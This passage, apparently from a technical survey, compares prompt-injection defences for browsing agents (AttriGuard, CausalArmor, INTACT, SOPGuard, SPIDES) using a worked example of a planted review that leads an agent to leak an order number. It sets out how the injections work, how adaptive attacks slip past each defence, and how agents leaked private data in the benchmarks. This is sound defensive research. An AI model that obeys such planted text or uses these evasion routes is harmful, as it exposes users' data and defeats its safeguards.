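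## Did the user's instruction or the page's text cause the action?

To find out whether a stranger's review made an agent open helper.example, someone has to change what the agent read and check whether it still makes the same tool call.

Two defences use this test. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent's decision with the pages reworded to sound less like instructions. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) removes one piece of text at a time and measures how much less likely the call becomes. Both work while the agent is running, so they can stop a bad call. An investigator could run the same tests after an incident, but would need the exact text the model received, which software such as OpenClaw doesn't save.

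He et al. reject the simpler method of asking the agent why it acted, because a model that has accepted a planted instruction can make up a reason that seems to fit the user's task.

### How AttriGuard replays a decision

He et al. sort tool calls into two groups. A call is *intent-supported* if the user's task justifies it, given what has happened so far. It is *observation-driven* if the agent would make it only when untrusted content influences the agent more than the task warrants. The definition allows for some influence, since an agent that summarises reviews has to read them, and what they say will affect its next steps. Pages may supply facts and details for the user's task, but not new goals.

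In theory, a quantity called the *control effect* separates the two groups. Let *pₜ*(*c*) be the probability that the agent makes call *c* at step *t*, given everything it has read. Let *pₜ*⁽⁰⁾(*c*) be the probability if the same content could still inform the agent but no longer steer it. Then

CE*ₜ*(*c*) = log *pₜ*(*c*) − log *pₜ*⁽⁰⁾(*c*).

A large value means that the call is observation-driven. In practice, nobody can calculate it exactly. Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, and no known method removes all the steering from a text while keeping all the information. AttriGuard approximates the comparison as follows:

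1. The agent proposes one or more tool calls. If it proposes none, AttriGuard lets its answer through.
2. A second language model rewrites the newest content the agent has read, to weaken any instructions in it.
3. AttriGuard puts together a second history. It contains the user's task and the agent's past actions unchanged, but has the rewritten content in place of the original.
4. The agent's model chooses its next action from this second history. This is the replay.
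5. AttriGuard compares each original call with the calls in the replay. It carries out a call that "survives" the comparison and blocks one that doesn't. After a block, the agent receives an empty result and a warning to keep to the user's task.

Both runs keep the same past actions because, if the replay started from the beginning, the agent might read the same pages in a different order. Its later calls would then differ for reasons unrelated to an attack.

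The rewriting has three levels. Level 1 turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences, because agents tend to react strongly to text that looks like a tool call. Level 2 also turns commands into descriptions, so "open this page" might become "the text mentions opening a page". Level 3 also removes claims that one step requires another. The main experiments use level 2.

At level 2, the prompts instruct the rewriting model to delete, not just reword, any passage presented as a message to the assistant. If this removes the address in the stranger's review, the replayed agent can't open that address, regardless of how it would have reacted to a milder version of the review. The failed replay would then show that the agent got the address from the page, but not that the review's wording led the agent to open it.

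#### When a call survives

A call fails if the replay doesn't use the same tool. It passes if the replay uses the same tool with the same arguments, ignoring differences in formatting. If only the arguments differ, another language model is given the user's task, the original call and the replayed calls, and judges whether the original still fits the task. For example, a summary with different wording should pass, but a message to a different recipient should not.

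In the kettle example, the agent's call to open helper.example (R6) would fail if the replayed agent went straight to writing its summary. If the replayed agent instead opened another page of the shop's reviews, the tool would match but the address wouldn't, and the judge would have to compare the two addresses. Its instructions are to reject a call to a suspicious address that conflicts with the replay.

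### AttriGuard's results

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models: Gemini-2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama3.3-70B. They mainly used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, Slack, travel and banking tasks. They left out 4 of its 96 user tasks and 62 of its 944 task-attack pairings. In these, either the user had handed the decision to untrusted content or the attack needed no tool call.

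Without a defence, some attacks succeeded more than 75% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. AttriGuard reduced the success rate of all four types of attack to zero or nearly zero on every model. The table gives more detailed results for the other two models. The times come from runs under one of the attacks.

| Model | Defence | Average attack success | Tasks completed with no attack | Average time per task |
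|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | None | 16.89% | 57.61% | 11.48 s |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 0% | 67.39% | 32.40 s |
| Llama3.3-70B | None | 15.48% | 59.78% | 14.23 s |
| Llama3.3-70B | AttriGuard | 0% | 54.35% | 41.22 s |

AttriGuard made each task take about three times as long. It also doubled Llama's input, from 22,770 to 45,419 tokens. Gemini's total rose only slightly, because without a defence it already spent many tokens carrying out the attackers' instructions.

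With GPT-4.1-mini, attacks succeeded 12.17% of the time at rewriting level 1 and never at level 2. He et al. also let the agent act directly on the rewritten text, without a separate replay. This stopped the attacks too, but the agent completed only 61.76% of its tasks, compared with 70.59% under normal AttriGuard, presumably because the rewriting removes details it needs.

Attacks still succeeded on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, at average rates between 17% with Gemini and 52% with Qwen. He et al. attribute this mainly to cases where the user's instruction asks for the sensitive action, which AttriGuard correctly allows under its definition. They don't report how many successes this explains, so the zero success rate applies only to AgentDojo.

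#### Attacks adapted to the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can adjust the planted text until something gets through. To simulate this, He and colleagues had a language model write and revise attacks on 61 sampled cases, with up to 200 attempts per case. It had a description of the defence and could see which calls the defence had blocked. AttriGuard ran at level 3. These are the results for Gemini-2.5 Flash:

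| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier looks for injections | 4.92% | 52.46% |
| PromptArmor | A language model deletes injections | 0% | 29.51% |
| MELON | The agent runs again without the user's request | 0% | 81.97% |
| AttriGuard | The agent runs again with weakened content | 0% | 6.56% |

MELON also reruns the agent, so a rerun alone doesn't make a defence robust. With Llama, adapted attacks on AttriGuard succeeded in 6 of 61 cases (9.84%), but 61 cases are too few for a precise estimate. With Gemini, raising the limit to 500 attempts didn't help the attacker.

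All the successful attacks aimed to get the agent to visit a certain website. A hint that the site had more detailed information was now enough without an order, because the agent could treat the visit as part of its task, as it also did in the replay.

Despite the low percentages, this weakness matters for browsing agents because much of their work is opening pages. A review that mentioned a full test report at helper.example might get an agent to visit the site in both runs. R6 should be harder to disguise, because a review would also need to give the agent a reason to put the user's order number in the address.

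### The leave-one-out score in CausalArmor

CausalArmor measures influence with probabilities. Kim and colleagues write the model's input at step *t* as *Cₜ* = (*U*, *Hₜ*, 𝒮*ₜ*). Here *U* is the user's request, *Hₜ* is trusted material such as system instructions, and 𝒮*ₜ* is a set of untrusted pieces of text, or *spans*. If the agent proposes action *Y*, the leave-one-out score of any component *X* is

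Δ*ₓ*(*Y*; *Cₜ*) = log *P*(*Y* | *Cₜ*) − log *P*(*Y* | *Cₜ* \ *X*),

where *Cₜ* \ *X* is the input without *X*. The score is high if removing *X* makes the action much less likely. Kim and colleagues divide it by |*Y*|, the number of tokens in the agent's output, so that long outputs don't automatically get larger scores. They write the result as Δ̄*ₓ*.

CausalArmor then compares each untrusted span *S* with the user's request. It flags the span if

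Δ̄*ₛ* > Δ̄*ᵤ* − τ.

At the default threshold, τ = 0, the method flags any span that contributed more to the action than the user's request did. It flags more spans as τ increases, and τ can be negative.

Since many companies don't disclose their models' probabilities, a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, calculates the scores. It processes the full input and all the shortened versions in one batch to save time. But the scores then describe how Gemma would react to the text rather than how the agent's own model would. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which scores from models of different sizes agreed closely. They also found that the defence stopped nearly all attacks when the stand-in model had more than 12 billion parameters. A stand-in is therefore good enough for a defence, but its scores give an investigator only indirect evidence of why a particular agent acted.

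CausalArmor checks only actions that its operator has listed as privileged, such as sending a message or running a program. Kim and colleagues treat searching and reading as harmless, so R6 could pass without a check, even though opening the address sends the user's order number to another site. To catch such leaks, an operator would have to list opening an address as a privileged action.

### An example with invented probabilities

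Suppose the 20-token call for R6 has a log-probability of −1.0, or a probability of about 37%. Without the user's request, the log-probability falls only to −1.2, or about 30%. The agent would probably have opened helper.example whatever the user had asked. Without the stranger's review, the log-probability falls to −25.0, or less than one in 70 billion.

The scores follow directly:

- Δ̄*ᵤ* = (−1.0 + 1.2) / 20 = 0.01
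- Δ̄*ₛ* = (−1.0 + 25.0) / 20 = 1.20

The review's score is far higher than the request's, so CausalArmor flags the review.

This example assumes that the software treats the review as a separate span. In Kim and colleagues' implementation, each span is the complete result of one tool call. If the agent read the whole kettle page with one call, CausalArmor would remove the shop's description and the other reviews as well. The score would then show that some text on the page led to R6, but not whether the shop or the stranger wrote it.

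### Cleaning the text and masking the reasoning

CausalArmor sends each flagged span to another language model, Gemini-2.5 Flash, along with the user's request and the tool's name, rather than simply blocking the action. This model removes planted instructions and keeps facts that the user's task requires.

The agent may already have accepted the planted instruction in its reasoning. Kim and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice of a rent increase and follow it. An attacker has added a claim to the notice that the agent must first send a payment to unlock the full document. Even after CausalArmor cleans the notice, the agent's earlier notes still contain this claim, and the agent sends the payment.

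CausalArmor therefore replaces all the reasoning the agent wrote after the first flagged span with a short placeholder. The agent then chooses its action again from the cleaned text. In the example, it drops the payment and looks up the scheduled rent transfer. Without this masking, the average success rate of attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

An investigator would also want the original versions, because the cleaned transcript no longer contains the planted text or the reasoning that followed from it, probably the two most useful pieces of evidence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that masking may make problems harder to trace.

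#### Results

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo with three agent models. Their description of the experiment includes Gemini-2.5-Pro, but their results table has Gemini-3-Pro instead. The table's attack column shows the highest success rate among three types of attack.

| Model | Attack success, without → with CausalArmor | Tasks completed with no attack, without → with | Time with no attack |
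|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 32.47% → 0.62% | 53.61% → 56.26% | 1.30 times |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 18.97% → 0.46% | 89.44% → 82.47% | 1.27 times |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 8.85% → 0.11% | 92.78% → 86.60% | 1.22 times |

CausalArmor adds much less delay than AttriGuard, partly because it checks only privileged actions. But with CausalArmor, the two stronger models' task completion rates were about six or seven percentage points lower.

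DoomArena is a harder test that takes place in an online shop, where a language model follows the conversation and adapts the product catalogue to mislead the agent. CausalArmor cut the success rate of these attacks on Gemini-3-Pro from 88.87% to 3.65%. This result isn't directly comparable with AttriGuard's, because the attacker used against AttriGuard optimised its text against the defence over hundreds of attempts and this one didn't.

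Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability of a successful attack:

*T* · |𝒴*ₘₐₗ*| · e^(−(β + γ)).

*T* is the number of steps and |𝒴*ₘₐₗ*| the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the planted text is gone, and γ how much the cleaned text adds to this preference. With 10 steps and 5 harmful actions, β + γ = 8 gives a limit of about 1.7%. If β + γ = 3, the formula gives 2.5, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Kim and colleagues provide indirect evidence that β and γ are positive but don't measure their size, so the formula doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

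### When the user wants the agent to follow the page

Now suppose that a user has bought a printer and tells the agent to follow the steps on the manufacturer's setup page. One step is to register the printer at a certain address, and the agent opens it. The user didn't know the address, so the agent could only have got it from the page. With invented numbers again, the scores might look like this:

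| Call (20 tokens) | Log-probability with everything | Without the user's request | Without the untrusted text | Δ̄*ᵤ* | Δ̄*ₛ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R6: open helper.example | −1.0 | −1.2 | −25.0 | 0.01 | 1.20 |
| Open the registration page | −0.8 | −3.8 | −22.8 | 0.15 | 1.10 |

The page's text influences both calls more than the user's instruction does, so CausalArmor flags both at τ = 0, although the user authorised only the second.

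A text has *influence* over an action if changing the text would change the action. It has *authority* if the principal has allowed the agent to follow it. The review and the setup page both have influence, but only the setup page has authority, which comes from the user's instruction.

With a different threshold, τ = −1, CausalArmor would flag R6 but not the registration. But that works only because of the numbers chosen here. If the registration address also contained a long serial number from the page, the page's score would rise, and the call could look worse than R6.

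### The test in *Influence Is Not Authority*

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Influence Is Not Authority*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. In one version the user includes Alice's account number, and in the other the agent looks it up with a legitimate banking tool. The user authorised the same payment both times, and only the source of the account number differs.

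They built 24 cases of this kind, six each for bank payments, emails, calendar invitations and additions to a Slack workspace. They made 96 harmless variants from these. For comparison, they added calls that used the same tool for something the user hadn't authorised, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice.

CausalArmor's code wasn't available, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt its score from the published description. They calculated the scores separately with Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B. When the required value came from the tool instead of the user, the score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases with both models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing an authorised call with an unauthorised one did. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 with Gemma.

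The score does still contain some information about attacks, since unauthorised calls looked worse on average. But no threshold separated them cleanly from the harmless ones:

| Scoring model | Threshold | Harmless variants flagged | Unauthorised calls caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | τ = 0 | 41 of 96 (43%) | 36 of 48 (75%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Set to avoid all false alarms | 0 of 96 | 12 of 48 (25%) |
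| Gemma-3-12B | τ = 0 | 53 of 96 (55%) | 44 of 48 (92%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | Set to avoid all false alarms | 0 of 96 | 18 of 48 (38%) |

In the closest comparison, which matched authorised calls with unauthorised ones, the default threshold flagged 30 of 48 authorised calls with Llama and 35 of 48 with Gemma. Unauthorised calls were only about 1.2 or 1.3 times as likely to be flagged. An investigator who started with even odds that a call was unauthorised would raise that probability to about 55% after seeing a flag.

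That figure applies to cases built to expose the problem, and Ahad and colleagues don't claim to know how common such cases are in everyday use. But they found the same pattern in a small sample of ordinary benchmark tasks. The user's request dominated in 75% of the agent's privileged decisions when the user had supplied the necessary value, and in about 17% when the agent had to look it up.

#### AttriGuard in the same study

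Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard on calls from the 24 cases, with 240 trials each for authorised and unauthorised calls. It blocked 113 of the authorised calls (47%) and 87 of the unauthorised ones (36%). The difference is too uncertain to show that it blocks authorised calls more often, but there is no sign that it recognised the unauthorised ones.

The replay seems to be the weak point. An unauthorised call matched the replay exactly in 138 of 240 trials, and AttriGuard then let it through automatically. This happened with only 70 of the authorised calls. Among calls that reached the judge, AttriGuard blocked 85% of the unauthorised and 66% of the authorised ones. The judge was therefore somewhat better at telling the two apart, but fewer of the unauthorised calls reached it.

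Results from complete tasks were more favourable. In 70 runs with text that conflicted with the user's instruction, the unauthorised outcome occurred 17 times without AttriGuard and twice with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent usually went on to do what the user had asked. But in all nine runs where it blocked an authorised call, the user didn't get the authorised result.

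Ahad and colleagues also found that, after certain blocks, the version of AttriGuard they tested let the next group of tool calls through without checking them. This fault affected 18 of 168 privileged calls. An investigator therefore can't assume that AttriGuard checked and approved every call it didn't block.

Another defence, AgentWatcher, has a language model apply written rules to the text that influenced the agent. It flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised calls and only 4 of 24 authorised ones when that text agreed with the user. When the text conflicted with the user's instruction, it flagged all 48 calls, including the 24 in which the agent had ignored the text and done what the user wanted.

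### What the two methods offer in reply

Both papers came out before this study, but each contains a partial answer to it.

CausalArmor responds to a flag by cleaning the text rather than refusing the action. In the landlord's notice example, where the user had told the agent to follow the document, CausalArmor removed the attacker's payment but kept the rent increase, and the agent carried on with the task. When Ahad and colleagues ran their reconstruction on 26 harmless decisions, it triggered cleaning in 18 of them, adding about 2.4 seconds each time. They measured this extra work but not whether it made any tasks fail.

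This is a reasonable defence of CausalArmor as a security tool, but it doesn't help with attribution, because the flag still isn't evidence that the user didn't want the action. The cleaning model now has to determine what the user authorised, by classifying the steps on a setup page as part of the task or an attack on it.

AttriGuard counts a call as intent-supported if the replayed agent still makes it. If the user says to follow the setup page, the replayed agent will probably still open the registration address, because the request itself gives it a reason to. That classification would be correct, but if an attacker had edited the page, a harmful step could pass for the same reason. He et al. exclude such cases from their aims when the user has let untrusted content fully determine the action. They consider the attribution still correct and see the remaining problem as whether the content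 is authentic.

They draw the line at complete delegation. For example, a user might ask an agent to email Alice if a page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page's language can legitimately determine which of them gets the email, but an email to Carol would still count as an attack. This seems right in principle, but real instructions are often less clear. "Set up my printer" may or may not cover creating an account, agreeing to a subscription or installing other software from the setup page.

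He and colleagues also suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it. This would let some authorised actions go ahead, although the Claude Code experiment showed how readily people approve dangerous requests. Request policies such as CELLMATE's avoid the problem by setting permissions before the agent reads anything.

### Chance variation between replays

A language model can give different answers to the same input. In their tests, He and colleagues used settings meant to prevent this but still saw occasional differences between runs. They attribute these mainly to companies sending requests to different versions of their systems. A call can therefore fail the replay by chance.

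The risk of a false block grows with the number of tool calls in a task. If each legitimate call had a 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, a task with 18 calls would have about a 30% chance of at least one false block. AttriGuard's results are consistent with this. On the travel tasks, which needed up to 18 tool calls, Llama completed about 20 percentage points fewer tasks with AttriGuard than without it.

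A live defence usually has time for only one replay, but an investigator can run many. Suppose the agent opens helper.example in 19 of 20 replays with the original review and in none of 20 without it. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but 20 replays can't rule out that the agent opens the site up to about 14% of the time without the review. The investigator also needs access to the same version of the model, which the company may have changed or withdrawn since the incident.

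Leave-one-out scores need less repetition because they use the probability directly. Their main uncertainty comes from calculating that probability with a different model.

### Instructions spread over several pages

Removing one span at a time can miss a cause that appears twice. Suppose the agent has also read the stranger's instruction on a second page. If either copy is enough to cause R6, the log-probability of R6 might fall only from −1.0 to −1.1 when CausalArmor removes one copy, and to −25.0 only if both were gone. Each copy would then get a score of 0.005, below the user's 0.01, and CausalArmor would flag neither.

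AttriGuard avoids this problem because it rewrites everything the agent has read. Kim and colleagues leave tests that remove several spans at once for future work. They argue that an attack normally needs one decisive passage to trigger the harmful action, and they found CausalArmor robust against AgentDojo attacks that developed over several steps. They don't report a test with duplicate instructions.

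In other attacks, the planted text and the harmful action are several pages apart. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to add a reaction to a GitLab issue. A hidden instruction in the issue tells the agent to create a deploy token, a credential for accessing a project, and send it to an attacker. The agent has to open the settings, find the tokens page and create the token before it can send anything.

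The agent creates the token on one of GitLab's own pages. It needs that page to find the right button, so removing the page would make the click very unlikely. Removing the issue might do the same. Both could therefore receive high scores, although only the issue contained the instruction. An investigator would have to read both to see which one gave the agent the goal and which only showed it where to click.

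AttriGuard's fixed history is also a problem in long attacks. Its replay keeps the agent's past actions and any reasoning recorded with them. If an early step, such as opening the settings, is allowed because it looks harmless, the reasoning behind it stays in the history and may lead the replayed agent to create the token too. CausalArmor's results without masking suggest that such leftover reasoning can matter.

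### Injected text that changes only an argument

An attacker may leave the user's chosen action in place and change one detail, such as the recipient of a payment. Checking that the replay uses the same tool won't catch this. Ahad and colleagues had three models repeat privileged decisions from earlier tasks and looked for changes that an overall check of the task had missed. They found such changes in 23 of 78 combinations of model and decision, and in 22 of those 23 the model still used the intended tool.

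When the original run and the replay produce different arguments, AttriGuard uses a judge that sees the user's task but not the pages the agent read. If the task is "pay the plumber" and the two runs give different account numbers, the judge cannot independently check which is correct. It is instructed to treat the replay as the safe version. If the rewriting leaves the attacker's number in place, both runs may contain it, and the call then passes without reaching the judge.

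CausalArmor scores the whole call, so it can miss a small change caused by the page's text when the user's request accounts for most of the call. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the kettle with the best reviews, and a planted review leads it to choose a different kettle. Removing the request might lower the log-probability of the purchase by 12. Removing the review might lower it by only 3, because the agent had some chance of choosing that kettle anyway. The request has the larger effect, so CausalArmor doesn't flag the review.

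Account numbers have the opposite problem because a model can hardly guess one. Whichever text supplied the number will get a high score, whether that text came from an attacker or from the user's own bank. When Ahad and colleagues moved a required value from the user to a tool, that value accounted for nearly all of the change in the score.

An investigator could get a clearer result by scoring each argument separately. For the kettle, the investigator would measure how much the review changed the choice of model once the agent had decided to buy a kettle. This would show which text determined the model, but the investigator would still have to decide whether the user had left that choice to the reviews.

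The same approach could extend to R8, the image in the agent's answer. Neither AttriGuard nor CausalArmor would test it, because both check only tool calls. But an investigator could remove the stranger's review from the saved input, have the model answer again several times, and count how often the image still appears.

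## Does tracking where page content came from settle whose instruction it was?

Reruns and leave-one-out scores test a text's influence after the agent has read it. Software can record where each piece of a page came from before the agent reads it. If the agent's software had recorded that a stranger wrote the review that led to R6 (the visit to helper.example), it could treat the text as untrusted from the start.

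Browsers already give every document an origin, but an origin identifies the site that served the content, not the person who wrote it. The review came from shop.example together with the price and the "more reviews" button, so the browser treats it as the shop's own content.

### The serving site and the author

A browser can attribute content to a site even though someone else created it. When an outside company's script adds something to the shop's page, the browser attributes the addition to the shop. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a "Buy Now" button that an advertiser's script created in another company's page. The browser also attributes customers' writing to the shop when the shop's server saves it and later sends it out as part of its own pages.

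Iqbal's system, INTACT, corrects the first problem but not the second. The table shows INTACT's rules applied to the kettle page, with some content added.

| Content | Author | Author according to the browser's origin | Author according to INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The shop | The shop | The shop |
| Advertisement in an embedded frame | The advertiser | The advertiser | The advertiser |
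| Button added by an advertiser's script | The advertiser | The shop | The advertiser |
| Review from the shop's own database | A stranger | The shop | The shop |
| Review added by an outside review company's script | A stranger | The shop | The review company |

INTACT gets the last row only partly right, but treating the review as outside content would be enough to make the agent's software cautious. The software gets no such warning about the review in the shop's database. Iqbal states that INTACT assumes the site is honest and trusts whatever the site's own server sends.

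### How INTACT represents a page

INTACT runs on ordinary Chromium. Before a page's scripts start, it adds a script that intercepts the commands for creating and changing page elements. It reads the call stack to find out which script gave each command, and treats a change as untrusted if it can't identify the script. It produces a representation called GENTREE, with one record for each element. The record contains the element's text, the parties that created or changed it, and the actions an agent can take on it, such as clicking a link.

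In September 2026, Iqbal collected the front pages of 1,270 popular websites. On average, the browser attributed 10% of a page's elements to third parties, while GENTREE attributed 22.7%. The browser wrongly attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself. This error was more common among the elements that matter most to an agent, affecting 90.3% of those that accept text and 92.2% of those that submit forms.

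These figures rely on GENTREE's own attributions being correct, and GENTREE defines third-party elements broadly. It counts an element the shop wrote as third-party if an outside script changes the element's text or attributes, or merely listens for clicks on it. GENTREE also identifies companies by registered domain, so it classified travel-assets.com as a third party on the travel site Vrbo, although Vrbo owns it.

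### One element at a time

A conventional agent gives the model the whole page, so one element's text can affect what the agent does with any other element. INTACT separates these decisions:

1. It divides the page's code into chunks of about 1,500 characters and has the model pick the one where it can best do the task.
2. It shows the model each element in that chunk separately. The model also sees the user's request and a list of the operations chosen so far, but no text from other elements.
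3. The model decides whether to click the element, type in it, select an option or do nothing.
4. Ordinary code checks that the element permits the chosen operation. If the element is third-party, INTACT asks the user before acting on it.

To test this, Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 pages and told the model to behave like a hijacked agent that follows planted instructions. A conventional planner followed the attack on 797 pages (73.1%). With INTACT, 140 attacks (12.8%) added a step to the plan. A conventional agent would carry out that step, while INTACT would at most ask the user for consent, so the two figures don't measure the same harm.

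In 132 of the 140 cases, the attacker had instructed the agent to use the attacker's own element, and the model usually proposed clicking a planted "Continue" button. The conventional planner copied data from elsewhere on the page into the attacker's text field in 345 of 546 attempts. INTACT's planner never did, because the data wasn't available to the model when it chose what to do with the field.

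In the kettle example, INTACT would probably prevent R6 even though it misclassifies the review as the shop's own text. A paragraph has nothing to click, and while the model is processing the review, it can't see the order number or act on anything else. But if the review contained an ordinary link, INTACT could click it without asking the user. Iqbal's tests also left out summary requests like the kettle user's. To write a summary, a model has to read the reviews, and the image address behind R8 could enter its answer at that point.

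INTACT's plans would help an investigator because each step is tied to the one element the model was processing. Apart from the user's request, that element is the main text to examine. Planted text outside that element can also influence the step by affecting which chunk the model picks and which earlier operations appear in its list.

This separation raises the median planning time to 83.2 seconds, from 2.5 with the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that parallel calls would reduce this to 12.5 seconds but hasn't built that version. A judge model rated only the conventional plan as suitable for 40 tasks (3.7%). Its ratings were inconclusive for roughly a third of the plans, and Iqbal didn't run them to see whether they worked.

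### SOPBench: how often agents carry data between sites

INTACT deals with one page at a time, but an agent also retains what it read on earlier pages. The browser's *same-origin policy* stops a script on one site from reading data on another, but not an agent from reading an email and then typing its contents into Reddit. The policy also lets people copy and paste between sites, on the grounds that they choose to.

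*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents move data this way when the user hasn't asked them to. It pairs ten kinds of page that contain private information, such as banking, email and pharmacy pages, with five sites where a leak could do harm: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are synthetic to avoid exposing real data.

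In the main test, the agent first does a task that involves private data on one page. It then does an ordinary task on a second page, where planted text tells it to write down the private data. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

All five agentic browsers in the study leaked data. The published results cover 50 pairs with three runs each. Added up, they show leaks in 99 of 150 runs for OpenAI's Atlas, 92 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100 for Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, had violation rates from 3% to 100% depending on the pair. With Google Forms, its rate was 100% for nine of the ten sources, perhaps because a form that asks for personal details looks normal.

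Leaks also happened without an attacker. When Wang and colleagues embedded a private page inside another site's page and asked BrowserOS to summarise everything visible in a text box, it copied the private data every time. The user had more or less asked for this, so whether the agent did anything wrong is debatable. The researchers saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained planted text.

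### How SOPGuard follows the data

To prevent these leaks, Wang and colleagues added a system called SOPGuard to BrowserOS. It works in four stages:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with an origin label, a mark that says which site it came from.
2. When the agent writes something new, SOPGuard asks the agent's own model which stored texts it used. The new text receives the labels of all of them.
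3. Before the agent enters text in a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the action and asks the user to approve or deny it.

SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to 0.00, presumably with paused actions counted as prevented leaks. It had no statistically significant effect on how well the agent completed its tasks, and it increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%.

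But SOPGuard's labels have the same limitation as the browser's origins. The stranger's review, the price and the order number would all have the label "shop.example". If the review contained an instruction to post the order number in a public comment on the shop's own site, the labels would match and SOPGuard would allow the comment.

R6 carries the number to another site, so the labels would differ. However, Wang and colleagues give filling in a field and typing as examples of the actions SOPGuard checks. If SOPGuard checks only such actions, an agent could still send the number by opening a URL that contains it.

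### How SPIDES labels and hides content

A site's operator usually knows which parts of its pages come from customers. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge for *information-flow control*, which labels data, passes the labels on to anything made from it, and checks them before the data can affect an important action or be sent somewhere new.

In SPIDES, the user keeps a list of trusted origins, and the operators of those sites add two labels to the elements of their pages. The first indicates whether the operator vouches for the content. The second, *R*, is the set of parties allowed to read it. SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public, and everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

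SPIDES also keeps a label for the agent's *context*, meaning everything the model has read so far. The context starts as trusted and public. If the model reads anything untrusted, the context becomes untrusted. If it reads something limited to a set of readers *R*, the context's readers, *R*ᶜ, become *R*ᶜ ∩ *R*, the parties that belong to both sets. The label can only become stricter during a task.

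A single review could therefore restrict everything the agent does afterwards. To avoid this, SPIDES replaces any text that would tighten the label with a placeholder such as "[var_2]". The agent can pass the placeholder to a second model without tools, for example to get a summary. The summary then becomes another placeholder. The agent can also choose to reveal the hidden text and accept the stricter label.

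Before an action, SPIDES can apply two tests:

- *Trusted action*: neither the context nor the action's input contains untrusted information.
- *Permitted flow*: the site that would receive the data belongs both to *R*ᶜ and to the readers of any hidden data in the action.

Clicking, opening a page or submitting a form on a trusted site must pass the first test, because the user may have an account there. On other sites, these actions can pass either test, as can typing without submitting on any site. If an action fails this check, SPIDES asks the user.

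In the kettle example, suppose the shop is a trusted site and helper.example isn't. The shop has labelled its reviews as untrusted and allows only the user and the shop to read the order number.

| Action | Before the agent reveals a review | After it reveals one |
|---|---|---|
| Click "more reviews" (R5) | Allowed | Ask the user |
| Open helper.example with the order number (R6) | Allowed | Ask the user |
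| Open helper.example without private data | Allowed | Allowed |

R6 is allowed in the first column because no stranger could have influenced the decision. The address would have to come from the user or from text the shop vouches for. In the last row, a stranger's instruction may have caused the visit, but SPIDES permits it because the visit reveals nothing private and the user is assumed to have no account there. The agent might also obtain the summary without revealing any review, so the planted text would never reach the model that controls the browser.

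#### Guarantees and results

Zverev and colleagues guarantee that untrusted text can't influence an important action, or cause data to reach anyone not permitted to read it, unless the user approves. This holds for any model, even one that obeys every planted instruction, but only if the labels are correct, the user has accounts only on trusted sites, and the browser and the agent's software are not compromised.

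The guarantee covers the agent's tool calls. When a click makes a page's script send further requests, Zverev and colleagues leave those to the site's operator and ordinary browser security. SPIDES would therefore check the click that triggers R5, but not R5 itself or the advertising pixel, R3. It also wouldn't stop the chat window from loading R8 if the order number had already got into the answer.

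Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 invented websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, so whenever a planted instruction reached the agent's main model, the test software replaced the model's choice with the actions the attacker wanted. The table combines their results across kinds of task and attack.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, SOPGuard | Attacks succeeding, SPIDES |
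|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 57.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.2% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 53.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.2% | 92.5% | 73.2% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES partly because the model provider's safety filters sometimes blocked passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of this material from the main model.

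SOPGuard does much worse here than on SOPBench because these attacks include leaks within a single site and unwanted actions that move no data between sites. In one attack, a message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile were on the same site, so SOPGuard didn't ask for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES stopped it every time because saving the profile was an important action and the agent had read an untrusted message.

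### What a label proves

Suppose an investigator finds that the address in R6 had the label "shop.example". The label is evidence that the address contained data from the shop, presumably the order number. But the label would be the same if the user had told the agent to send the number to helper.example. The stranger's instruction may have added no label of its own, because it determined where the number went but supplied none of the digits.

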